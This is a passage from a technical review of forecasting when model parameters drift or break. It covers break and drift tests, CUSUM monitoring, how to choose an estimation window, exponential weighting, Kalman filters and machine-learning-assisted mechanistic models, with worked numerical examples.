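The test's null hypothesis is a break of the critical size rather than no break, so its critical values are higher than those of the usual test. At the 5% level, the critical value for a known break date is 7.00, compared with 3.84 for the usual test. When the date is unknown, the critical value falls from 23.7 for a break 15% of the way through the record to 16.7 at the midpoint and 11.4 at 85%. The ordinary Quandt-Andrews search over the same dates has a critical value below 9.

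The critical size of a break depends on the horizon only if the model has several parameters. If g is the only parameter, both the bias and the estimation error grow in proportion to h, so the critical size is the same at every horizon. In a mean-reverting series, a break in the coefficient may be important five steps ahead but irrelevant fifty steps ahead, where the forecast depends almost entirely on the long-run mean.

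Boot and Pick applied the test to a large set of American macroeconomic and financial series. Breaks that mattered for forecasting were only a third to a half as common as the Quandt-Andrews test suggested. Accounting for only those breaks gave a lower average mean squared forecast error than accounting for every break the Quandt-Andrews test found. The method assumes that the parameters are constant before and after a single break. If they drift steadily instead, the data after the estimated break are also partly out of date.

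### Monitoring forecasts as data arrive

All these tests apply to a completed record, but a working forecaster receives a new error at each step. Repeating an ordinary test each time produces too many false alarms. If an analyst tests whether the average error is zero at the 5% level after every new observation, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% after 10 observations and 37% after 100.

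The statistician E. S. Page proposed a cumulative-sum rule for this problem in 1954, originally for industrial quality control. Let z(t) be the latest one-step forecast error divided by its normal standard deviation. The rule starts with S(0) = 0 and updates

S(t) = max[0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k]

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test raises an alarm when a running sum S(t) exceeds a threshold H. At each step, the test adds the forecast error's deviation from its expected value and subtracts an allowance k, usually half the shift worth detecting. The allowance brings the sum back towards zero while the model is working. The test resets negative totals to zero so that a long run of good forecasts doesn't delay the response to a later change. A second sum, with the signs of the deviations reversed, detects shifts in the other direction.

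Suppose the forecaster knows g well from a long record, and g then jumps by 0.025, half the standard deviation of the noise. With k = 0.25, the upward sum performs approximately as follows.

| Threshold H | Average steps between false alarms | Average steps to detect the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77 | 13 |
| 6 | 250 | 21 |
| 8 | 740 | 29 |
| 10 | 2,070 | 37 |

Each increase of 2 in the threshold roughly triples the time between false alarms but adds only about eight steps to the detection delay. Gradual drift is harder to catch early. If g starts to rise by 0.001 per step, a test with a threshold of 8 takes an average of 30–40 steps to raise an alarm, by which time g has risen by more than 0.03.

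Page's rule eventually gives a false alarm even if the model never changes. The econometricians Chia-Shang James Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proposed a stricter approach in 1996, which limits the probability of ever giving one. The analyst first needs a historical period of m observations in which the parameters were stable. Monitoring then begins, with a boundary that widens over time. For the running total of standardised recursive residuals since monitoring began, one suitable boundary after n new observations is

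± √{(m + n) [5.99 + ln(1 + n/m)]}

In large samples, the total has a 5% chance of ever crossing this boundary if the parameters stay constant. This guarantee makes detection slower. With m = 100, if g jumps by 0.025 as soon as monitoring starts, the expected total reaches the boundary about 110 steps after the jump. If the jump comes 400 steps later, the delay is about 170 steps. The delay grows because the boundary is wider, and because a model that keeps re-estimating from all past data adapts slowly and partly absorbs the change.

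Machine-learning systems often monitor an error rate instead. The Drift Detection Method, published by João Gama and colleagues in 2004, tracks the fraction p of predictions that are wrong and its standard error, √[p(1 − p)/n] after n predictions. It stores the values of p and the standard error from the point where their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when the current sum exceeds the stored p by two stored standard errors, and declares drift at three. The system then trains a new model on the data collected since the warning. ADWIN, a 2007 method by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà, keeps a window of recent errors and drops the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part.

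For a numerical forecast, a prediction could count as "wrong" when the outcome falls outside the 95% interval. In the running example with steady drift and a rolling window, the miss rate stays at about 5% one step ahead, so the Gama method would have almost no change to detect. At twenty steps, the miss rate rises to 24%. After 400 forecasts with a 5% miss rate, the method would need about 50 more at 24% to declare drift, because the old successes still count in the average. These detectors also cannot distinguish a change in the parameters from an increase in noise.

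### The cost of missing a break

Analysts usually accept a 5% false-alarm rate by convention, however much harm a late detection would do. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, developed an alternative for the Bank of England, which sets interest rates using forecasts two to three years ahead. With their method, analysts choose the false-alarm rate that minimises the expected loss from changing a sound model or keeping a broken one.

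The best false-alarm rate can be far above 5%. For example, suppose that the test statistic is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that a break shifts its mean from 0 to 1. A one-sided 5% test misses the break 74% of the time. If false alarms and missed breaks are weighted equally, the best threshold is 0.5, halfway between the two means. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate are then both 31%.

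Chiu and colleagues applied the method to Bank of England forecasts of 13 economic series at horizons of 1 to 12 quarters, comparing the average error in 2012–2016 with the average in earlier years. Nearly all the chosen false-alarm rates were above 30%, and some reached 50%, which suggests that the test could barely distinguish a break from chance. The chosen rates were often much lower, between 5% and 30%, when the test also used the correlations between errors for different series. A break in the consumption forecasts, for example, gives information about the GDP forecasts.

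The method gives equal weight to cases with and without a break. If only one series in ten had changed, a test with a 31% false-alarm rate and 69% power would be wrong in about 80% of its alarms. That may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts an analyst to look more closely, but the test would be a poor rule for replacing models automatically. Chiu and colleagues treat a rejection as the first step in triage.

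### Errors at several horizons

Drift is easier to see in long-horizon errors because the bias it causes accumulates, while random shocks partly cancel. In the running example with a rising g, the bias at one step is 0.0105 and the typical random error is 0.051. At twenty steps, the bias is 0.40 and the typical random error is 0.32.

However, the 20-step error contains no new evidence, because the 20 one-step errors after the origin add up to it exactly if the forecaster keeps the estimate of g fixed. With a 20-step window, the 20-step error is 20 times the difference between the average increase after the origin and the average increase before it. Testing whether this difference is zero is the same as a Chow test at the midpoint of a 40-step record, except for the need to estimate the noise. This is why the two tests have almost identical power.

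Long-horizon errors also take longer to observe. The error of a twenty-step forecast is unknown for twenty steps, although an analyst can track the forecast's progress in the meantime by adding up the one-step errors.

Multi-step forecasts from neighbouring origins overlap. Two twenty-step forecasts made one step apart share 19 of their 20 future shocks and most of their estimation window, so their errors have a correlation of 0.93. The errors are independent only when the origins are at least 40 steps apart, so a 200-step record contains only five independent errors. A test that treated all the overlapping errors as independent would greatly overstate the certainty of its result. The Bank of England comparison had the same problem because its 20 quarters of recent forecasts cover less than two separate 12-quarter periods.

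Forecast revisions provide some of the information sooner. When the forecaster updates a twenty-step forecast one step later for the same target date, the average revision should be zero if g is constant. With steady drift it is 0.03, against a typical random revision of 0.11. That ratio is slightly higher than the one for one-step errors, and the revision is available just as soon. Rossi describes a 2020 model by Clark, McCracken and Mertens that combines the latest forecast error with revisions for later quarters to track changes in forecast uncertainty at several horizons.

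How the error changes with horizon can also help show why accuracy fell. In the running example, a 10% rise in σ raises the typical error by 10% at every horizon, while steady drift raises it by 2% at one step and 61% at twenty. An error that is normal up to some target date and then grows linearly suggests a break at that date. These patterns are only clues, because wrong equations can also make errors grow unusually fast with the horizon.

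Testing each horizon separately raises the chance of a false alarm. Four tests at the 5% level can have up to a 20% chance of at least one. An analyst can avoid this by combining the horizons into one statistic and simulating its distribution under constant parameters. The simulation uses the same overlapping forecast origins and re-estimation scheme as the real forecasts.

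## How much past data to use when re-estimating

Each time forecasters re-estimate a model, they must decide how far back the data should go. A longer window makes the estimates less noisy but more out of date. The best length depends on the noise, the speed and form of the drift, and sometimes the forecast horizon.

### Rolling re-estimation step by step

In the running example, a forecaster with a window of W steps repeats the same routine at each origin T:

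1. Collect all values up to y(T) as they stood at time T, without later revisions.
2. Average the last W one-step increases, which require the W + 1 values from y(T−W) to y(T), and use the result to forecast at every horizon.
3. When y(T+1) arrives, move the origin forward one step and repeat.

If you choose W using past forecast errors, a historical test must use only the errors known at each forecast origin T. For twenty-step forecasts, the latest known error is from the forecast made at T − 20.

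The delay also affects direct forecasts, because the newest predictor whose outcome h steps later is known comes from time T − h. With h = 20, the last 40 observations contain only 20 complete pairs of predictor and outcome.

### The best window under steady drift

When g rises by v at each step, two terms in the MSFE depend on W: the estimation noise, h²σ²/W, and the squared bias from drift, h²v²(W + h)²/4. A longer window reduces the noise but increases the bias. Their sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to W is zero, which gives

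W²(W + h) = 2σ²/v²

With σ = 0.05 and v = 0.001, the right-hand side is 5,000. The best window is about 17 observations for h = 1, 12 for h = 20 and 10 for h = 40. The window shortens as the horizon grows because the lag and the later movement cause errors of the same sign. The MSFE squares their sum, so each extra step of lag raises it more when the later movement is large.

| Window W | Typical error, h = 1 | Typical error, h = 20 |
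|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0549 | 0.559 |
| 12 | 0.0524 | 0.486 |
| 17 | 0.0522 | 0.496 |
| 40 | 0.0546 | 0.660 |
| 100 | 0.0712 | 1.225 |

One-step errors are a poor guide to the best window length for long forecasts. Lengthening the window from 17 to 40 observations raises the typical one-step error by less than 5%, which is hard to detect in a short record, but it raises the twenty-step error by a third.

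The best window also depends on the speed of the drift, which the forecaster rarely knows. If g rose ten times more slowly, the best window would be 79 observations for h = 1 and 73 for h = 20.

### The best window for a wandering rate

If g follows a random walk whose steps have variance q, the squared error in the estimated rate is approximately

σ²/W + qW/3

The first term is noise and the second is lag. Their sum is smallest when

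W = σ√(3/q)

For q = 0.000001, which moves g by about 0.0045 over twenty steps, the best window is 87 observations. For the faster wandering considered earlier, with q = 0.00002, the best window is 19 observations, so the 20-step window was almost ideal there.

The best window length does not depend on the forecast horizon, because the window has no effect on the error from later changes in g. A window twice or half the best length raises the squared error in the estimated rate by only about 25%.

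### Using data from before a break

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that keeping some data from before a sudden break often produces better forecasts than discarding all of it. The older data can reduce variance by more than they add in squared bias.

Suppose g jumped by 0.02 ten steps ago. Adding n older increases to the ten since the jump reduces the variance of the estimate to σ²/(10 + n) and introduces a bias of 0.02n/(10 + n).

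| Older observations added | Variance | Squared bias | Squared estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000250 | 0 | 0.000250 |
| 5 | 0.000167 | 0.000044 | 0.000211 |
| 10 | 0.000125 | 0.000100 | 0.000225 |
| 20 | 0.000083 | 0.000178 | 0.000261 |
| 90 | 0.000025 | 0.000324 | 0.000349 |

Including five older observations cuts the squared error by about 16%. Boot and Pick's test compares only the post-break data with the full record, so it would not cover this intermediate window.

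In the running example, Pesaran and Timmermann's formula for the best share of pre-break observations in the window becomes

share = σ² / (2 n₂ Δ²)

where n₂ is the number of observations since the break and Δ is its size. Here the share is 0.31, or between four and five older observations. Three steps after the break the formula gives a share above 1, which means that the forecaster should still use the whole record. The case for old data is stronger after a small or recent break. It is also stronger if the noise was lower before the break, because the older observations are then more precise.

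These results assume that the predictors are independent of the noise at all dates. That assumption fails in an autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own past values. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2003) found that the best window in these models depends on the direction of the break as well as its size. Short samples tend to underestimate how persistent a series is. If persistence fell at the break, adding data from the more persistent period before it may partly offset this bias.

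The formula requires the date and size of the break, which are both hard to estimate. In their 2006 simulations, Pesaran and Timmermann compared several practical methods for one-step forecasts of a series that depends on its own last value and on a predictor. The table gives each method's MSFE divided by the MSFE from using all 100 observations, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Simulated change | Only data after the estimated break | Window chosen by cross-validation | Average over many windows |
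|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| Persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after observation 50 | 0.630 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| Persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after observation 75 | 0.649 | 0.815 | 0.732 |
| Predictor's effect rises from 1 to 1.5 after observation 50 | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Noise standard deviation rises from 1 to 4 after observation 50 | 1.104 | 1.033 | 1.039 |

No method was best in every case. Estimating the break date worked well for large breaks, while methods that ignored the date tended to do better for small ones. Plugging estimates of the break into the formula for the best share usually did slightly worse than discarding the older data, which Pesaran and Timmermann attribute to errors in the estimated date and size.

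### Choosing a window by its past errors

Cross-validation, as Pesaran and Timmermann use it, chooses the window that would have forecast best in the recent past. The forecaster sets aside the last part of the record, say 25 of 100 observations, for evaluation. For each candidate starting date, they estimate the model on data from that date to each forecast origin in the evaluation period, forecast the next value, and average the squared errors. For the real forecast, they use the starting date with the lowest average.

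The evaluation period limits how recent the starting date can be. In the simulations, each candidate window needed at least ten observations before the evaluation period. With a break after observation 75, even the shortest window contained about ten observations from before the break. This explains much of the poor result of 0.815 in the table.

A short evaluation period also makes the choice of window length noisy. In the running example with steady drift, a rolling window of 17 has a lower expected one-step error than a window of 40. But over 25 forecasts, the longer window would have the lower average squared error roughly one time in four.

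Giraitis and colleagues chose the rate at which old data lose weight by minimising past one-step errors over nearly the whole record. They proved that, for large samples and several forms of change, this choice gives nearly the lowest possible forecast error within a given family of weights. The selected rate does not measure drift, because recent observations also help to predict the next one when the mean is constant but successive noise terms are correlated. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.7, exponential weights reduced the MSFE by 33% compared with the average of the whole sample.

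### Comparing windows with a fitted trend

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, developed a criterion for parameters that change smoothly. The best window would give the forecast closest to the one based on the true current parameters. Since nobody knows these, the method substitutes an estimate that allows for a trend:

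1. Test whether the parameters are constant. If the test does not reject constancy, use the full record.
2. Otherwise, choose a longer pilot window by cross-validation and fit a model in which each parameter follows a straight line over time.
3. Take the values at the end of these lines as estimates of the current parameters.
4. Choose the rolling window whose forecast is closest to the forecast from those values.

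In the running example, the third step fits a straight line to the one-step increases and takes its end point. This removes the lag caused by a steady trend, but the end point is about twice as noisy as the plain average of the same increases. With 100 increases, its standard error is 0.010, compared with 0.005 for the average, so the pilot window has to be long.

Inoue and colleagues proved that the best window length grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the length of the record. The formula for steady drift gives the same result. If g changes by a total of D over the record, then v = D/T, and for one-step forecasts W is roughly (2σ²T²/D²)^(1/3). The T^(2/3) growth assumes that D stays fixed as T increases, so the drift per step is smaller in a longer record. If the drift simply continues at the same speed as the record gets longer, the best window length stays the same.

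The range of window lengths searched can exclude the best one. In their simulations, Inoue and colleagues considered windows of at least 1.5 × T^(2/3) observations, or about 32 when T = 100. In the running example with v = 0.001, the best window is shorter than this minimum.

Inoue and colleagues' method for choosing the window, unlike several earlier ones, also covers forecasts more than one step ahead. They tested it on American data, forecasting from 1984 to 2014. For output growth, it often beat a fixed window of 40 quarters, reducing the typical error by 1.3–7.7%. It hardly helped with short-horizon inflation forecasts, whose parameters appeared more stable, and it did less well during the 2007–2009 recession, when one extreme error had a large influence. The method is also limited by using a single window for all the parameters, even if some change much faster than others.

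Choosing a window is harder when the predictors are themselves estimates. Economists often summarise a hundred or more series with a few common factors, which are weighted combinations that capture much of the series' shared movement. The window then affects both the factors and the coefficients that link them to the forecast. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) extends the criterion by fitting local trends to the relationships between the series and the factors, and between the factors and the forecast. The number of series also limits accuracy, because a longer window cannot make up for having too few series to estimate the current factors.

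Djogbenou simulated 100 series over 100 time steps. When the relationships changed, the new method's typical error was 46–58% of the error from using the full record, compared with 55–69% for the earlier criterion, which treats the estimated factors as if the forecaster had observed them. When nothing changed, the new method did 2–4% worse than using the full record. The gains are large partly because the simulated changes were large, with the factor's coefficient tripling and the intercept rising fivefold.

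### Extending the window until it fails a test

*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) proposes a rule that needs no model of how the parameter changes. The forecaster uses the longest window of recent data that does not perform significantly worse than any shorter one. To compare two windows, the forecaster estimates the parameter from each and measures how well both estimates fit the data in the shorter window. The forecaster rejects the longer window if its estimate fits worse by more than a set threshold.

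For an average with squared-error loss, the difference in fit is the squared difference between the two windows' averages. The threshold falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the shorter window, because an average over more data is less noisy. To save computing time, the forecaster can try window lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and permanently drop data that the rule has excluded.

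Huang and Wang proved an upper limit on the total extra loss, compared with always knowing the best current parameter. For a broad class of problems, the limit grows with the number of stretches in which the parameter is nearly constant, meaning that it moves by no more than the approximate error in estimating it from that stretch. With steady drift in the running example, such a stretch lasts about 14 steps. No method can guarantee a better result, apart from logarithmic factors.

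These guarantees do not specify the constant in the threshold, which can greatly affect forecast error. Suppose the forecaster in the running example rejects a window when its average differs from that of a shorter window by more than two standard errors of the shorter window's average. Ignoring noise, steady drift of 0.001 per step would not trigger a rejection until the window reached about 65 steps. At a twenty-step horizon, that window has a typical error of 0.89, compared with 0.49 for the best window.

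Huang and Wang applied their adaptive rule to nurse staffing, using records of emergency department visits in New York City. Using data from more than six months back doubled costs compared with using only the previous week's data. The adaptive rule reduced costs by 3–64% relative to various alternatives.

In *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, Li, Lyu and Wang (2026) calculate the threshold from the data instead of using a fixed formula. They repeatedly resample the shorter window, re-estimate the parameter each time, and record how much worse the new estimate fits the original data. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these differences. For daily returns, they resample blocks of consecutive days to preserve the links between neighbouring observations.

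They applied this method to two measures of financial risk. Value-at-risk is a loss that an investor should exceed only rarely, for example on 5% of days, and expected shortfall is the average loss on those bad days. In forecasts for the S&P 500 share index from the end of 2006 to October 2025, the average score was as follows (lower is better):

| Method | 2006–2025 | 2008 financial crisis | Covid-19 | 2025 tariffs |
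|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled threshold | 2.264 | 3.251 | 4.050 | 2.312 |
| Huang and Wang's threshold | 2.315 | 3.185 | 3.875 | 2.386 |
| Fixed 250 days | 2.357 | 3.663 | 4.175 | 2.389 |
| Fixed 750 days | 2.417 | 4.041 | 4.222 | 2.302 |
| All past data | 2.445 | 4.178 | 4.141 | 2.329 |

The new method did best over the whole period, with a score 4% lower than that of the 250-day window, but another method beat it in each of the three crises. In simulations, Li and colleagues found larger gains after sudden breaks. When the mean followed a random walk, a fixed 250-step window was about as accurate as the new method. Part of the new method's advantage over Huang and Wang's threshold in those simulations may come from the choice of constant, which was ten times larger than in the S&P 500 comparison.

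### Averaging over windows

A forecaster who is unsure which window to use can make a forecast from each and average them. Every window includes the newest observations, but only the longest includes the oldest, so the average gives more weight to recent data.

Pesaran and Pick derived exact results for a break in the mean in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*. Their calculations include the case above, a jump of 0.02 in g ten steps before the end of a 100-step record. Averaging over all windows from 2 to 100 steps requires no knowledge of the break and gives a squared estimation error of 0.00023, compared with 0.00025 for the ten post-break observations alone and 0.00035 for the full record. If there was no break, averaging raises the one-step MSFE by about 0.9% of the noise variance.

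In Pesaran and Pick's simulations, averaging also beat using only the data after an estimated break when the jump was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. When the jump was one standard deviation, the break was easy enough to locate that discarding older data worked better. They then forecast weekly returns on 20 share-index futures. Averaging had the lowest typical error overall, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

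### Exponential weights

Exponential weighting reduces the influence of old data gradually instead of dropping it at a fixed age. In the running example, the forecaster updates the estimated rate with

new ĝ = old ĝ + λ × (latest increase − old ĝ)

An observation j steps old has a weight of λ(1−λ)^j. The estimate's memory is roughly 1/λ steps and serves the same purpose as the window length.

If g follows a random walk, the formulas of Giraitis and colleagues imply that the best memory is about σ/√q. With q = 0.000001, this is 50 steps, so λ is about 0.02. Exponential weighting then gives a squared error of about σ√q in the estimated rate. The best rolling window gives a squared error about 15% larger, and weights that fall in a straight line to zero over 129 steps come within about 3% of the exponential figure.

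A rolling window does worse here because it gives an observation 86 steps old the same weight as the newest. But if g rises steadily, the best exponential weights and the best rolling window are almost equally accurate for one-step forecasts. The shape of the weights usually matters less than the length of the memory, since when g wanders, doubling or halving the memory raises the squared error by 25%.

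### Tracking the parameter with a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter treats the parameter as a hidden state that moves over time. Each new observation partly corrects the current estimate, and the size of the correction depends on how uncertain that estimate is. For a wandering growth rate, the forecaster keeps an estimate ĝ and its error variance P, and updates them at each step:

1. Add q to P, because g may have changed since the last step.
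2. Calculate the gain, K = P/(P + σ²).
3. Move ĝ by K times the difference between the latest increase and ĝ.
4. Multiply P by 1 − K, because the observation has reduced the uncertainty.

After many steps, the variance that step 1 adds equals the reduction in step 4, and the gain settles at a constant value. At that point, the variance P just before each observation satisfies

P² = q(P + σ²)

With σ² = 0.0025 and q = 0.000001, P is 0.0000505 and the gain is 0.0198. The filter then does the same calculation as exponential weighting with λ near 0.02, which gives it a memory of about 50 observations.

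The filter differs from fixed exponential weights at the start of a record. If the forecaster knows nothing about g at first, the gain begins near 1, then falls to about 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in an ordinary average of all the data. It levels off near 0.02 after about 100 steps. The filter therefore uses nearly all of a short record.

The next table compares the methods for this slowly wandering rate.

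| Estimate of g | Squared estimation error | Typical error, h = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling window, 20 steps | 0.000131 | 0.576 |
| Rolling window, 87 steps | 0.000057 | 0.462 |
| Average over all windows up to 196 steps | 0.000050 | 0.450 |
| Kalman filter or exponential weights, λ = 0.02 | 0.000050 | 0.449 |
| Exact present rate | 0 | 0.349 |

The methods differ only in how much they reduce noise and lag. None of them can reduce the error of 0.349 that remains when the forecast uses the exact present rate, because that error comes from future shocks and later changes in g.

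The filter is the best linear method only if g follows a random walk and the forecaster knows q and σ. After a sudden jump in g, a filter with a gain of 0.02 still has 37% of the resulting error after 50 steps and 14% after 100. A rolling window of 87 steps has 43% after 50 steps but none after 87. Huang and Wang warn that a wrong model of how the parameter moves can lead a forecaster to rely on data from very different past conditions.

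If g follows a steady trend, the Kalman filter can also reduce the error from later movement by including the slope v as a second state and extrapolating the rate. If the slope is constant, this amounts to fitting a straight line to the one-step increases. At a twenty-step horizon, the line becomes more accurate than the best rolling window after about 42 steps of steady drift. After 100 steps, its typical error is 0.32, versus 0.49 for the window.

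This advantage depends on the trend continuing. If g stops rising at the forecast origin, the two methods have almost the same typical error, 0.38. If g instead starts to fall by 0.001 per step, the line's error rises to 0.53 while the window's stays at 0.38, because the window's lag partly offsets the reversal.

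## Simulations in which the true drift is known

A researcher who sets the drift in a simulation can find the causes of a forecast error by replacing the forecaster's estimates with the true values, one at a time, and measuring how much the error falls. Orrell's team similarly controlled the parameter error by setting one Lorenz parameter slightly wrong and keeping it constant.

The table gives the typical error of three forecasters in the running example when g rises by 0.001 per step. The first estimates g from the last 20 increases, the second knows its present value, and the third knows both its present value and its future path.

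| Horizon h | Estimated g | True present g | True future path of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.167 | 0.158 |
| 20 | 0.510 | 0.307 | 0.224 |
| 40 | 1.319 | 0.879 | 0.316 |

The last column contains only the effect of future shocks. Exact formulas give these values for this simple model, but most nonlinear systems have no such formulas, so researchers have to simulate those systems.

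### Coefficients that vary between windows

Chakraborty, Wang and Ramazi developed a method for forecasting with drifting coefficients in *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning*. It has five steps:

1. List candidate terms for the equations, such as each variable, its square and the products of pairs. Fit them to the rates of change over the whole training record, drop terms with coefficients near zero, and refit until the coefficients settle.
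2. Pick the remaining terms that correlate most strongly with the rate of change. Let their coefficients and the constant term vary, and hold the other coefficients fixed.
3. Refit the varying coefficients in successive windows of 7 to 28 days.
4. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each varying coefficient from temperature, humidity, wind speed and precipitation.
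5. Put the predicted coefficients back into the equations and run them forward.

They first tested the method on a simulated epidemic, with S susceptible and I infected people:

dS/dt = 100 − β(t)SI − 0.1S

dI/dt = β(t)SI − 0.2I

The transmission rate β(t) moves around an average of 0.0003 in yearly and half-yearly cycles, with small random fluctuations. One of the half-yearly cycles alone can change β(t) by about half its average within a 30-day forecast. The simulation ran for 1,500 days.

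The second test system contained a resource population and the consumers that eat it. Its growth, consumption and death rates were constant, so it shows what the method does when no parameter drifts. The researchers scaled every series from 0 to 1, so an error of 10% is a tenth of that series' range. The table gives average absolute errors, with the forecast errors averaged over 30-day test periods.

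| Series | Fit, varying coefficients | Fit, fixed coefficients | Forecast, varying coefficients | Forecast, fixed coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (drift) | 0.9% | 29.7% | 10.0% | 13.8% |
| Infected (drift) | 1.7% | 29.9% | 9.9% | 14.0% |
| Consumers (no drift) | 1.9% | 21.5% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Resource (no drift) | 2.5% | 31.1% | 5.4% | 5.1% |

Varying coefficients cut the error of fit by more than 90% in the epidemic, but cut the forecast error by only a little over a quarter. They also greatly improved the fit to the consumers and the resource, where no parameter drifted, but did not improve those forecasts. A much better fit with varying coefficients is therefore poor evidence of parameter drift. The fixed-coefficient errors of 11–38% quoted earlier for the consumers and the resource were also errors of fit. They probably arose because small coefficient errors gradually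 shift the timing of the population cycles over a long run, whereas refitting the model every few weeks can correct the timing.

The forecasts depend on future weather. For the simulated systems, Chakraborty and colleagues generated the weather independently of the transmission rate, so it contained no information about how that rate would change. The epidemic forecasts must have improved for another reason, perhaps a better average value for the coefficients.

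The team also tested two purely statistical models, a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees. The models' errors were about 21% or more for the epidemic and 16–19% for the consumers and resource. This is weak evidence against machine learning, because both models predicted the populations from the unrelated weather, without the current population sizes as inputs.

On real data, the method used the recorded weather for the days it was forecasting, which a forecaster would not have had. Its average error for methane near Alberta's oil sands was 12.0%, compared with 24.5% for fixed coefficients. For counts of cyanobacteria in lakes, its error was 3.0%, compared with 3.3% for fixed coefficients and about 2.2% for the neural network.

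The paper reports errors of less than 6% for forecasts up to a month ahead, but for the epidemic this holds only if the researchers choose the window length and the number of varying coefficients after seeing the outcomes. With those choices, the epidemic errors fall to 2.2–2.5%. In one test period, cross-validation using only earlier data selected six varying coefficients, and reducing the number to one cut the error for infected people from 25.8% to 0.5%.

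### A bound on the forecast error

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error of a forecast that starts from the exact state:

error(t) ≤ (δ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1), with δ = ε_lib + B ε_par

Here ε_lib is the largest error caused by missing or wrong terms, ε_par is the largest error in the predicted coefficients, and B limits the size of the terms that those coefficients multiply. L limits how fast two nearby states can move apart under the equations. The formula has the same form as Leith's law, with δ as the new error per unit of time, and the bound is proportional to δ.

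The bound can be too loose to be useful because it always assumes that errors grow, whereas a stable system may shrink them. If δ is 0.001 per day and L is 0.1 per day, the bound is 0.017 after 10 days and 0.19 after 30. If L is 0.2 per day, the bound after 30 days is 2.0, twice the range of a series scaled from 0 to 1.

A further theorem states that if the true coefficients vary continuously, changing the model's coefficients enough times gives a tighter error bound than any constant coefficients can. The proof works because a step function with many small steps can follow a curve more closely than a constant can. A tighter bound does not guarantee a smaller error, however. The steps also have to follow the true coefficients during the forecast period, when nobody has observed them, so constant coefficients may do better if the random forest predicts the true ones badly.

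### States in which a parameter change matters most

The same parameter change can harm a forecast more from one starting state than from another. In the earlier example of a population that grows by 5% per step when small and levels off at capacity, the gap between two nearby population sizes grows by about 4% per step at 10% of capacity and shrinks by about 4% per step at 90%. A changed growth rate at first adds new error equally fast at both sizes, but that error then grows at the smaller size and shrinks at the larger one.

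*Assessing the predictability of nonlinear dynamics under smooth parameter changes* (Cenci, Medeiros and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of this idea to systems with several variables. Its measure is the volume contraction rate, the sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian. Despite the name, a high value means that a small cloud of nearby states is expanding, or shrinking relatively slowly.

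One study simulated five competing species with chaotic dynamics and picked pairs of states, one from the lowest 15% of volume contraction rates and one from the highest 15%. It applied the same random parameter change at both states and measured how far the system moved from its original path in each case. In 100,000 repetitions, the change had the smaller effect at the low-rate state about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The difference was clearer for very large deviations, which were much more likely from high-rate states.

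The team then trained a neural network on the 500 observations before each change and forecast up to 20 steps ahead. The network had no information about the change. Its average error was larger when forecasts started from high-rate states, at every horizon they compared.

The parameters jumped once, at the forecast origin, and then stayed constant, so this experiment tested structural breaks rather than gradual drift. The jumps could be large, since the published formula for the main forecasting test gives each one a standard deviation between one sixth of the parameter's value and the full value.

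Cenci and colleagues also applied the measure to more than 20 years of records of mussels, barnacles and algae on a rocky shore in New Zealand. They estimated the contraction rate from past data only. Forecasts made from states with a low rate had smaller average errors one to five months ahead, but the error distributions overlapped considerably, so a low rate did not guarantee a good forecast.

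The measure fails in the 1963 Lorenz system because the diagonal entries always add up to −13.7. The contraction rate is therefore the same for every state, even though some states are much easier to forecast from than others.

### Recovering a drifting parameter from the series alone

A Kalman filter can track a drifting parameter if the forecaster knows the equations. *Parameter inference from a non-stationary unknown process* (Owens and Fulcher, 2024) reviews methods for the harder problem of inferring how the hidden parameter moved from the observed series alone. Some methods train a prediction model on one stretch of data and treat its errors elsewhere as a sign of how far the parameter has moved. Others look for slow patterns, compare how often the series revisits earlier states, track changes in separate regions of the state space, or use Bayesian inference.

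Most studies had tested their methods on the Lorenz system or the logistic map, a one-line population model that can behave chaotically. Owens and Fulcher found that these tests are easy. They varied one parameter of each system by 10% either side of its usual value and split the series into windows of 1,000 observations. The mean of each window tracked the Lorenz parameter and the standard deviation tracked the logistic one, both with a squared correlation (R²) above 0.9 even when the measurement noise had the same variance as the signal.

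The Lorenz result follows from the system's equations. The trajectory circles two points at height r − 1, where r is the drifting parameter, so raising r lifts the whole trajectory. In the logistic map, raising the parameter spreads the values more widely.

Means and standard deviations failed on two other systems, the Langford process and the sine map, but another simple statistic worked for each, with an R² above 0.8 at two or more noise levels. For the Langford process, it was the time over which the series stays correlated with its own past, and for the sine map, it was the average frequency of the fluctuations.

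An analyst who does not know the system cannot tell in advance which statistic will work. In a follow-up paper on a method called feature-based slow feature analysis, Owens, Fulcher and Tamaki (2026) calculated 24 statistics in each window and then found the weighted combination z that changes most slowly. The weights minimise

average of [z(t+1) − z(t)]²

while keeping the mean of z at 0 and its variance at 1. Without the variance condition, the slowest combination would be a constant.

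Focusing on slow change makes the method less sensitive to irrelevant statistics. When the team added meaningless but correlated features to the logistic-map data, a standard method that looks for the largest shared variation had deteriorated badly by about 15 added features. The new method kept an R² above 0.99 with up to about 450.

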